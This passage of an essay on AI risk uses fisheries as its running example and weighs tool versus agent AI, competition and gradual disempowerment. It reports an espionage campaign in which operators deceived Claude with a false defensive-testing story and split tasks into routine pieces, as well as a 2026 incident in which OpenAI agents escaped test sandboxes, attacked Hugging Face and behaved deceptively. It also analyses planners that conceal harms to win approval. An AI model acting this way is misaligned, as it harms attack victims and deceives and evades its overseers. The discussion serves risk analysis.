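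Narayanan and Kapoor described a version of this problem themselves. They found that safer self-driving car companies were more successful. Waymo, the most cautious, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. People know whose car crashed, but nobody can easily trace a teenager's unhappiness to one company's recommendation software, so social media companies had little reason to be careful and regulators were slow to act. A declining fish stock looks more like the social media case. Dozens of fleets may have fished it, the water may also have warmed, and years may pass before anyone is sure there is a problem.

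The argument from slow adoption has another limit. In a May 2026 post on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, its proponents Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explained that the argument concerns jobs and the economy, where companies have to build products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. An attacker doesn't have to wait for any of that, and neither does a poacher, who can put a new system on his boat the day he gets it. Against such people, Kapoor and Narayanan relied on *resilience*, meaning defences spread across society that limit the damage when someone misuses AI. For fish, this would mean patrols, satellite tracking and dock inspections, which work the same way whether a person or a program planned the trip.

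### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best evidence that people will direct AI systems to do harm comes from computer crime. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*. The report described a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and judged, with high confidence, to be working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

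People chose the targets and built the software that passed tasks to Claude. They deceived Claude by telling it that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and by splitting the operation into pieces that looked routine on their own. Claude then did most of the work, from surveying the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data. Anthropic put its share at 80 to 90 per cent. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack to make decisions such as whether to move from surveying to breaking in, and what to take.

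The deception fits an argument Narayanan and Kapoor had made earlier that year, that whether work is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, and the request looks the same either way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that training a model to refuse bad requests will never be enough, and that the main defences have to operate where the attack arrives, as email filters do. A poacher could likewise split his season's planning into separate requests for a forecast of sea temperatures, the patrol schedule, and the price of tuna in Tokyo.

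Security specialists doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Some complained that the company hadn't published the technical traces that would let others check it or look for the same intruders. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), security researcher Dan Tentler couldn't see why attackers would get such dependable work from models when everyone else gets stalling and flattery. Anthropic reported that Claude overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its work. The company also first said that the attack made thousands of requests a second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several a second. When Senator Murphy called for urgent regulation after reading about the campaign, LeCun told him that he was being played by people who wanted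 rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

The critics have a good case against the exact percentage, which nobody outside Anthropic can verify. But the number matters less than it seems, because it measures labour, and a person can direct all of the work while doing very little of it, just as a fleet owner who never touches a net decides which fish his crews go after. Even if Claude did only half of the work, GTG-1002 would still have chosen the victims. The harm was done on human instruction, and an assistant that does most of the work makes such harm easier for anyone who wants to do it.

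The campaign shows that a person can use an AI system to do harm, but it doesn't show whether an AI system could also do harm without a person directing it.

### Who answers for it

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted tougher regulation and had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a well-known 2021 critique of large language models. In a statement that Mitchell quotes at length, they objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and led people to see agency where there was none. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training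 data and answer for their products' output.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots are servants that people design and own, and that it would be wrong to let anyone think of them as persons. She worried that if we treat a machine as a person, we may give it care that people need, and its owner may escape the blame for what it does. With the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, she later warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that making robots legal persons would give companies a way to avoid liability. A fishing company could register the AI agent that runs its trawler as a legal person with little money, let it strip a spawning ground, and leave nobody to sue who could pay for the damage.

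This is a strong argument about who should pay, but we can learn almost nothing from it about why the agent stripped the spawning ground. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for what an employee does on the job, even against orders. If a fleet owner hires a captain and tells him to stay out of a closed area, but he fishes there anyway, a judge can make the owner pay without deciding that the captain lacked a will of his own. The owner pays whether the captain was greedy or thought the owner's bonus scheme left him no choice.

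The same goes for AI. Suppose Pinker and LeCun were wrong, and a trained system came to want fish for its own sake and got hold of boats that nobody had meant to give it. The company that trained and released it would still be the right party to hold responsible, and probably more so. The claim about responsibility can therefore be true even if the claims about motives and power are both false.

People confuse who is at fault for harm with what caused it. Even if OpenAI or a fishing company is at fault, its system might still do harm when left alone. And a firm that gives an agent the chance to do harm can still be at fault if the agent chooses a destructive plan unprompted. To prevent the next case, we need to know what caused the harm as well as whom to fine, because the firm has to know what to fix.

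### After the summer of 2026

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun responded to the attack on Hugging Face by saying that the rogue agents came from leaky *sandboxes*, the sealed environments in which companies test software. In the same interview, Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he dismissed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity.

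Leaks are part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran without the safeguards the company uses in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release. But leaks explain how the agents got out, not why they were trying to. A program that only predicts text and waits for the next request would have stayed in the sandbox no matter how leaky it was.

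Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds on more points than LeCun did. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a system. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking.

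These admissions affect their central argument. In 2025, they had expected a system to prove itself on small tasks before anyone gave it power, but OpenAI's agents caused damage during the tests. People had decided what the agents should be connected to, but the agents didn't stay within those limits.

Kapoor and Narayanan stand by the rest of their argument. They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They are also somewhat reassured that the behaviour came to light early, while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. However, they no longer expect existing methods to be enough. Their 2025 essay held that keeping AI under control would require no technical breakthroughs, a claim that had drawn objections from critics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, called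 for urgent technical work on the goals of AI systems. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest heavily in new research. They would still put extra money into outside controls before work on the model's goals.

Those who care most about responsibility mostly criticized the vocabulary. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hides the real issues. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) made a similar complaint about "super intelligence", which President Trump had just recommended to the United Nations as a better name for AI. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) reports that Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected to the press treating people inside the industry as authorities, whether they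 promise wonders or predict doom.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, gave the most careful version of this case in reply to the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who had called the attack a wake-up call about agents that cheat and deceive. She said in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* (2026) that calling the agent reckless is a category error, because the recklessness was the company's. In her view, deceptive behaviour in a test is evidence of inadequate safety work by the developer, not of a will emerging in the software. She also thought the choice of words affects policy. Saying that the model "wanted" to break out leads us to fund research on its goals and accept such incidents as a consequence of progress, whereas we ask for compulsory testing, incident reporting and liability if we say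 that the company failed to contain it.

Dignum is right about the company, but part of her argument moves without justification from blame to cause. She wrote that an artifact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and testing that its developers chose. The behaviour does result from those choices, but that doesn't mean the developers chose the behaviour or could have predicted it. Barnett and Gillen worried that the same training rewards can produce different aims, which the trainers can't tell apart.

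The essay in Social Europe defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and its test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. By this standard, OpenAI's agents were instruments, because they broke out to complete a task someone had given them. But the essay also mentions that a minority of the agents declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical, which seems close to passing the test. Perhaps they were only following their training. If so, the test can't distinguish a system with its own values from one that has learned to refuse.

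Whether a human directs the system may not matter much for the fish. In *Roundup #87* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith accepted that the agents were obedient and thought their obedience was the problem. OpenAI had told them to be relentless, and they went far beyond any normal effort to finish the job, which led them to do things that the people in charge later didn't like. He saw an unavoidable tension between an AI doing what people tell it to and doing what is good for them. That is probably too pessimistic, since a good employee usually manages both. But he was right that a perfectly obedient agent can still do harm by using methods nobody asked for.

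The claim that harm needs a human who directs the system could mean two things. It could mean that somebody gave the system a task at some point, which was true of OpenAI's agents and would be true of almost any fishing AI that a company used. Or it could mean that somebody chose the harm, or at least knew about it and let it go ahead. GTG-1002's operators did, but OpenAI took more than two months to discover what its agents had been doing and, according to Social Europe, found out largely by accident. The critics' evidence supports the first, weaker reading, but people find the claim reassuring mostly because they take it in the second sense.

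## Whether AI can be kept a tool

An owner who can't be sure how an agent would fill an order could use a tool AI instead and decide for himself whether to follow its plans. People have argued since at least 2011 about whether anyone could build a very capable AI that only gives advice, and whether its owners would leave it that way.

### Google Maps for everything

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up the question because people kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In May 2011, he discussed the institute's work by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype. Early in their edited exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), they reached the point that interested Karnofsky most: he saw no reason why a computer that could predict the results of each possible action couldn't simply report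 its predictions.

He wrote out the program in a few lines of code. It turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of each possible action, and picks the action with the highest score. The last line displays that action to the user, much as Google Maps displays a route. Only the prediction step would have to do anything that existing people and computers can't.

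A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put the idea in general terms. A tool and an agent both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well. The agent executes A. For a company planning its herring season, the two procedures might look like this:

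| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take the data (D) | Sonar surveys, water temperatures, fish prices, past landings | The same |
| Find the plan (A) with the highest predicted profit (P) | Twelve boats to the northern bank in the second week of August | The same |
| Finish | Show the owner the plan, the expected catch, the stock likely to remain in spring, and the next-best plans | Charter twelve boats, pay the crews and send them to the bank |

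Karnofsky thought that building a tool instead of an agent would take little extra work, because the two share the difficult steps. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can have the program display its results instead of acting on them. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for example, but it could just as easily have displayed its best answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky also saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone. Google Maps gains nothing when you take its route, so tricking you into taking it would serve no purpose.

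He told Tallinn that even a tool AI would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to seize power than about people losing control of the program. Keeping an AI a tool may therefore prevent it from choosing harmful methods unasked, but it does much less to prevent harm that a user tells it to cause.

Tallinn's main objection was that a tool is very easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that queries the tool for what to do, does it, and repeats. His example was a program that kept querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the conversion was probably easy, but doubted that sensible people would want to do it. Google Maps would drive your car only if you connected the car to it, a step he called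 "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Tallinn also predicted that rival groups with such systems would try to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought it mattered little, because he expected the first reckless person with a powerful tool to win outright. In his 2012 post, he added that a programmer greedy enough to launch an untested agent would be unlikely to apply anyone's safety theory. He proposed security to keep people from launching unsafe agents.

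### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later in 2012. He argued that tools were not the obvious answer and that the last line of Karnofsky's program was not easy to write, but he didn't claim that tools were impossible or a bad idea.

If IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of positions. A program might likewise recommend a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that it would fold as predicted. After a dozen recommendations like these, the person in charge is approving plans on trust.

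A fishery that used an AI planner would have trouble checking its advice. Suppose the planner recommends leaving the northern bank alone until 9 August and then sending every boat for thirty hours. A skipper can judge whether the trip is practical, but not whether the herring will recover by spring, because that forecast rests on years of readings of temperature, plankton and the ages of fish. If the forecast is wrong, following the plan could overfish the stock.

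The company could require plans that people understand, but then the program needs a way to score explanations, and Yudkowsky thought this scoring could go wrong much as an agent's goal can. If it rewards the owner's satisfaction, a comforting forecast will score higher than a true one. If it rewards only the accuracy of what the owner comes to believe, the program may choose plans that are easy to predict over plans that are good.

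Yudkowsky also thought that Karnofsky had made the search for a plan sound too simple. No program can examine every possible action. Even for a Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution by turning the cube, researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least twenty moves and another fifteen to find a method that always solves the cube in twenty. They invented new mathematics and wrote new software to do it. A tool that improves on the best human plans may also have to do original research like this, and would then do a great deal before anyone sees a recommendation.

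How much this matters depends on what the program can access while it searches. Tallinn asked what would stop a system given a very hard question from taking over more computers to answer it. The program Karnofsky had in mind ran on the hardware it was given and used a fixed set of data, so it could not do this. A planner that can run its own code on an internet-connected computer might be able to, even if its instructions say only to produce a report.

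Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that people could judge a superintelligent plan only by the description that came with it, because the plan itself would be a long series of payments, emails and commands rather than a phrase like "cure all diseases". They couldn't train the program by choosing the better of two descriptions, because they would already need to know what the plan does. Armstrong allowed that they could try toy problems and spot checks, but he didn't think these offered much security for a plan that would change the world.

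He also thought the search would favour plans that people wouldn't stop. An agent might carry out a plan to kill people one at a time, but the same plan would score badly as a recommendation to humans, because they would become suspicious after the first victim or two and stop following it. A plan scores better if nobody wants to interrupt it until it is too late. By the same logic, a fishing plan that strips one bay by June might rank below one that thins out twelve bays evenly, because people would notice the empty bay and call the boats back.

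Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought he had treated the tool as an agent without saying so. They said a tool only reports which plan would score highest and isn't trying to get anyone to use it. Whether they are right depends on how the developers define the score. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) explains the difference between advice that a system optimises to produce a result and advice that it optimises to produce a result *if the client follows it*.

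Suppose a plan would earn the company £1 million but damage a spawning ground. If the description mentions the damage, the owner will accept the plan with probability 0.4. If the description leaves it out, he will accept with probability 0.9. A rejected plan earns nothing. A planner that maximises the money the company actually makes will compare

damage mentioned: 0.4 × £1,000,000 = £400,000

damage left out: 0.9 × £1,000,000 = £900,000

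and leave the damage out. If the planner instead maximises what the plan would earn once accepted, both descriptions score £1 million, and it gains nothing by hiding the damage.

This is a good answer to Armstrong's worry about seductive plans, but it doesn't ensure that the report mentions the damage. The two descriptions now get the same score, so the developers still have to reward the fuller one. They also have to avoid accidentally letting the owner's approval affect the score again. A company that trains its planner on customers' ratings rewards it for being persuasive, even if the company doesn't intend to. Drexler himself expected some developers to win customers with advice that appeals to them but harms them.

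### Why owners would let it act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist who writes as Gwern argued that people wouldn't keep AI as a tool even if tools were safe. Despite its title, the essay is mostly about what the AI's owners want. They would rather have an AI drive them to their destination than give them excellent directions, so an AI that acts is worth more to them. Gwern thought it would also be more intelligent than a tool.

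The economic half of the argument starts from *Amdahl's law*, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it improves. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast computer can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, so a faster computer can at most double the system's speed, which would be a crippling limit against rivals that trade in microseconds.

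Fishing is slower. If the owner needs six minutes to approve a ten-hour trip, his approval takes about 1 per cent of the time, and the company would gain almost nothing by removing him. The number of decisions threatens his job more than their speed does. If a planner sends a hundred boats a new course every hour, and each course takes him six minutes to read, he would have ten hours of reading every hour. He would have to hire many assistants, stop reading closely, or let the planner send the courses itself.

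Gwern also pointed to "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players did well by picking among several moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who follow a machine's advice for long enough may also lose the skill needed to correct it.

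But chess is an unusually good case for removing the human, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A fleet owner may be a much worse forecaster than his planner and still know that he would rather lose money than wreck a spawning ground. If the planner's score leaves out that preference, the owner's veto improves the result. Drexler made this point about engineering design, where people's judgements about what they want are part of the work.

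Gwern expected that law and the fear of rare disasters would slow the move to agents but not end the pressure for it. The US military had promised to keep humans in charge of its armed drones, but the Air Force struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee them. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit afterwards.

A tool can also change the world through the people who follow it. Gwern gave the example of navigation apps, which control no cars but can make traffic worse by sending too many drivers down the same streets. A fishing app could likewise draw many boats to one shoal. Suppose two hundred skippers pay for the same chart, and each freely decides to go where it shows the most herring. By evening they are all fishing the same shoal, although the app controls none of the boats and nobody decided to send two hundred of them.

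### Whether acting makes an AI smarter

The other half of Gwern's argument is that a system learns better when it chooses what to learn from. Suppose cod live everywhere south of some point on a 1,000-kilometre line and nowhere north of it, and a planner wants to find that point to within a kilometre. If it can choose where to trawl, it can start in the middle, check for cod, and repeat this in the half that must contain the boundary. Ten trawls are enough, because halving 1,000 kilometres ten times leaves less than one. With trawls at random places, it would typically need about two thousand. In general, the number of random trawls needed to locate the boundary within a fraction ε of the line grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of well-chosen trawls grows only with log(1/ε). Real cod aren't distributed so neatly, so the gain would be smaller, but Gwern cited similar results for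 more realistic problems.

He also gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and tried positions that weren't in the records. Learning to grip objects with a robot arm poses a similar problem, since a collection of random arm movements would probably include no successful grips.

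From examples like these, Gwern concluded that the best agent will always be at least as intelligent as the best tool, because an agent can behave like a tool by choosing not to act. He added that this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He also conceded that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

Gwern grouped very different things together as actions: a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine, its choice of which examples to study next, and a robot's movements in the world. An AI that decides to look twice at one corner of a sonar picture becomes a better tool without gaining any power to charter a boat. Even the cod survey needs very little power over the world. Karnofsky had suggested that a tool could recommend what data to collect, and that people could drop particular reviews once experience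 showed them to be unnecessary. A planner that names the next trawl site and waits a day for a research vessel gets the same ten-trawl answer, only later. Gwern's argument is good evidence that a capable AI needs to choose its own questions, but weaker evidence that it needs control of money.

### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler tried to show that people could have all the benefits of a general AI without building an agent with general goals. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, which together could do nearly anything. One service would develop new services, so the collection could keep growing.

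He thought people had missed this possibility because they pictured AI as a mind. Humans learn from any job they do, and they can't copy what they learn into someone else. AI systems can act and learn separately, and they can download new abilities. A fishing company could run the same fixed program on every boat, collect the data on shore, train an improved version there, test it, and install it across the fleet. The program wouldn't learn at sea, so it couldn't pick up a new aim there, but it could still have picked one up in training, which is the problem Barnett and Gillen described.

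Drexler addressed open-ended tasks such as curing cancer by pointing out that nobody does them as a single task. Biomedical research includes experiments, funding decisions, project management and clinical trials, and people and regulators oversee many of the parts. AI could take over the technical work piece by piece. Similarly, in fishing, one AI service could count fish on sonar, another could forecast currents, and a third could check every proposed plan for harm to the stock. Because the third would be a separate system with its own task, hiding the others' mistakes would not help it do that task.

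He also disagreed that competition would force people to hand over control, at least at the highest level. Machines have to control defensive missiles and fast trading because people are too slow. But an AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also offer a few excellent options and let a person choose. American nuclear strategy took decades to develop even though it provides for an almost immediate counterstrike. For a fishery, this would mean people set the fleet size and yearly catch, while machines steer around storms.

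In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander found much of this persuasive but raised several doubts. Some jobs, such as planning for a nuclear attack, have few past examples to train on and seem to require the common sense that people get from knowing about many subjects. Developers might also find it easier to produce that common sense by training agents in simulated worlds than by assembling services. Alexander also wondered whether thinking can go on for long without agency, since a good thinker has to decide which book to read and which part of the problem to try first. He expected developers to face pressure to build agents because agents are more effective, and couldn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

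Drexler himself conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought people would probably build unsafe agents eventually unless somebody prevented it. He hoped that advanced services would already exist by then and could help contain them. He also warned that services might start to behave like an agent when people connect them.

A fishing company could create a system that expands its fleet by itself by combining two programs that wouldn't do so alone. Suppose a routing service finds work for whatever boats the company has, and a purchasing service charters more boats whenever the existing ones are fully booked. Neither has the task of expanding the fleet, but each new boat gives the routing service room for more trips, and once it fills them, the purchasing service charters another boat.

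### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky was right that general ability would first reach the public as a tool, in the form of chatbots, but wrong that people wouldn't be tempted to go beyond tools. Waymo now sells rides in cars that pick a route and drive it, and software companies have turned their chatbots into agents.

Many of these agents work much like Tallinn's "master" program. Fairly simple software prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, gives the model the result, and prompts it again. The separation Karnofsky relied on is real, because the same model can answer questions in one product and take actions in another. But anyone with access to the model can add the last step of acting on its answers. Tallinn exaggerated only in calling this addition trivial, because companies have also had to train their models on long tasks to make them good at acting.

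Gwern's economic prediction has held up better than his prediction about learning. Chatbots got most of their general knowledge passively, by predicting text that people had already written. Developers later rewarded models for finishing tasks, which mainly improved what the models could do with that knowledge. In a note added to his essay, Gwern observed that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents convincingly after learning only to predict text. A developer who never trains a system to act may therefore still produce one that can predict how an agent would behave.

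The collection of narrow services Drexler described hasn't become the main way to achieve general ability. Slate Star Codex illustrated his view with a campaign-running service that could no more design a rocket than Photoshop could run a spreadsheet. People now ask one language model for campaign speeches, translations and engineering calculations. Drexler was more accurate about learning. Developers generally train a model centrally and then run many copies without changing them further. But a copy that keeps notes and reads them later can use what it found out, so its behaviour can change even though the model hasn't.

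The decisions that people still approve vary a great deal. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the operators left most of the work to Claude but kept the main decisions for themselves. Drexler expected roughly this division, with people in charge of strategy and machines doing the rest. Nobody made even the main decisions for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The espionage operators kept control of the important choices because that control was useful to them, so their case is little evidence of whether companies will keep control when they would rather not be bothered.

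### Stopping short of full autonomy

In 2012, Karnofsky could describe tools as the way nearly all software already worked. By 2025, people who preferred tools had to argue for a limit on what developers built. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

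Such a system could also supervise agents. Before a fishing agent sent its boats out, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the trip would do serious harm, and a separate rule would block the trip if it were too high. If the estimates were good, this would help with Yudkowsky's problem of plans that people can't check. It wouldn't remove Tallinn's problem, because someone could still ask the Scientist AI which plan would land the most cod, carry out the answer, and ask again.

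In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) saw the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. He wanted governments to prevent that combination, partly by limiting computing power. By his standard, a program that steers trawlers very well by itself might be acceptable if it could do nothing else. It would be more dangerous if it could also negotiate loans, write software and persuade ministers to raise the fishing quota.

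In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. At the bottom of their scale of autonomy, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which functions to run and whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code without human limits. They favoured systems that leave some control in human hands.

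Whether the fisheries-planning AI is a tool or an agent is a matter of degree. It remains a tool while it reads surveys and prices and shows its plans to someone who sometimes rejects them. If it can direct a research drone, it has a small power to act, but the drone catches no fish. Where overfishing is concerned, it becomes an agent when it can send a boat to a fishing ground without approval. It also becomes one in practice if the company dismisses any skipper who ignores its advice, even though a person still steers the boat.

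Permission to spend money is riskier than permission to steer, because a planner with a credit line can charter thirty boats instead of being limited to what the company's three can carry. A standing order to continue each season until told otherwise removes the point at which someone would normally ask whether to fish at all. Permission to write and run code, open accounts or change its own spending cap is riskier still, since it may let the planner get around the other limits.

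The owner can estimate how much fish he has put at risk by multiplying the most the planner's boats can catch in a day by the number of days before a person properly checks. Three boats that each land 40 tonnes a day could take 840 tonnes between weekly checks, and thirty such boats could take 36,000 tonnes between checks thirty days apart. A check counts only if the person has the time and knowledge to find a problem and the authority to bring the boats home.

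## The case that competition does the damage, whoever acts

Some writers blame competition, whether an AI overfishes by itself or a person directs it. An owner may check his boats every week and understand exactly what they are doing to the herring, but still leave them at sea because any fish he spares will probably end up in a rival's hold. Competition would push an AI in his place towards the same result.

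### The company as strawberry picker

Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that technologists find Musk's strawberry-picking AI plausible because they are used to companies that behave like it. A start-up aims to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, which is roughly what the AI does with strawberries. Chiang found it odd that these imagined machines could solve problems no human could, yet never considered whether their plan was a good idea, until he noticed that corporations rarely do either. The people who run them could, but they earn nothing by it. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

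Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the likeness is real but can't show that fears of AI are mistaken. A fusion power station would resemble a star, but that doesn't mean people will never build one. He also pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave these warnings before Silicon Valley's billionaires took them up, so the warnings can hardly be based on the billionaires' own habits.

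Alexander is right about the logic, but Chiang's point about companies still holds. Alexander even strengthened it with the example of Facebook, whose staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline. The company has no incentive to act on this. Pinker's assurance that a clever machine would work out what its owners meant therefore looks weaker, because an organisation full of people who understand a harm can still cause it.

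Chiang later relied less on the resemblance. In 2021 he told Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, as the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports. In an essay excerpted in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he asks how to keep AI that solves the problems people give it from helping corporations do harm. The AI he describes does what it is told, and the harm comes from what companies have reason to ask for.

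### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about where such requests could lead. Companies buy software that advises their managers, then find it can manage staff directly. Firms that automate make deals faster, so the others fall behind. Before long, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need, forming a network Critch called the "production web".

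People benefit for a while. Goods become very cheap, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Regulators struggle to build a case, because competition law mainly protects consumers, who are getting bargains. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines don't.

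Critch then retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Critch called this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If you distract one walker, he will catch up, and the group will get there whoever is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that in such cases you learn more from the structure of the market, including its regulation and unions, than from the conduct of any one firm.

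A weak point in the story is that Critch described the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters", which training had tuned for productive business. If so, the companies may have stopped serving their owners, and faulty training of the kind Barnett and Gillen described is partly to blame. An obedient AI manager would presumably tell its board that the water was running out and ask what to do.

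One answer is that the board may have ordered the AI to stop asking for approval, since rivals that don't wait for meetings win the contracts. Every board might want all of them to slow down, but none be willing to go first. This makes the story consistent, but it requires boards to keep failing to agree while their own drinking water disappears. Overfishing requires a much smaller failure, because board members don't need herring to survive.

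### When nobody needs the crew

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without them. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need people's taxes, and they need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

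If AI did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compared this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. People could lose their influence without any AI seizing power, even while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a catalogue of AI risks, also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

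Kulveit and colleagues doubted that the state would correct the economy, or that the public would correct the state, because influence runs in both directions. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people become more dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them.

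Fishing companies today need skippers, and a skipper can refuse to enter a spawning ground or tell a newspaper what he saw there. An automated fleet has far fewer people who could do either. Young people would also stop learning the trade once they expected machines to take it over, so a company couldn't easily go back to human crews.

But crews don't reliably protect fish. A skipper with a loan on his boat may want a bigger quota as badly as any company. Kulveit and colleagues count an institution as aligned when it gives people what they want, and people may want herring this year more than they want to protect the stock. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect that people would lose their say over the fishery, but a weaker reason to expect fewer fish.

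### Five companies and one stock

Suppose five companies catch the same herring under quotas that a ministry sets each year. One company lets an AI route its boats, fills its quota in fewer days and saves fuel, so the others do the same. Next they let the AI systems handle purchasing, and the systems order better engines and sonar as soon as these will pay for themselves. Finally, each company has its AI prepare its quota request. The scientists' estimate of the stock covers a wide range, and each AI argues, truthfully, that the figures at the top of the range could be correct. The ministry receives five well-argued requests for a larger catch and none for a smaller one, and it raises the quotas.

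Suppose each company that asks gets an extra 1,000 tonnes, worth £1 million in profit this year. Each extra 1,000 tonnes also costs the fishery £2 million in later catches, and the five companies share this loss equally, at £400,000 each. If only one company asks, it gains

£1,000,000 − £400,000 = £600,000

If all five ask, each company ends up with

£1,000,000 − (5 × £400,000) = −£1,000,000

Asking still leaves a company £600,000 better off than not asking, whatever the other four do. An AI that gives its owner honest advice about his profits will therefore tell him to ask, and all five owners lose a million pounds. The pressure is even stronger under open access, where anyone may fish and there is no quota.

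Every system here does what its human principal wants, without lying, breaking a rule or acquiring an aim of its own. Each owner would have approved his own company's plan if he had seen it beforehand, but he would have objected if he had seen all five plans together and the loss they would cause. The harm is therefore not quite harm on instruction. It isn't harm by unrequested means either, since the owners requested the means.

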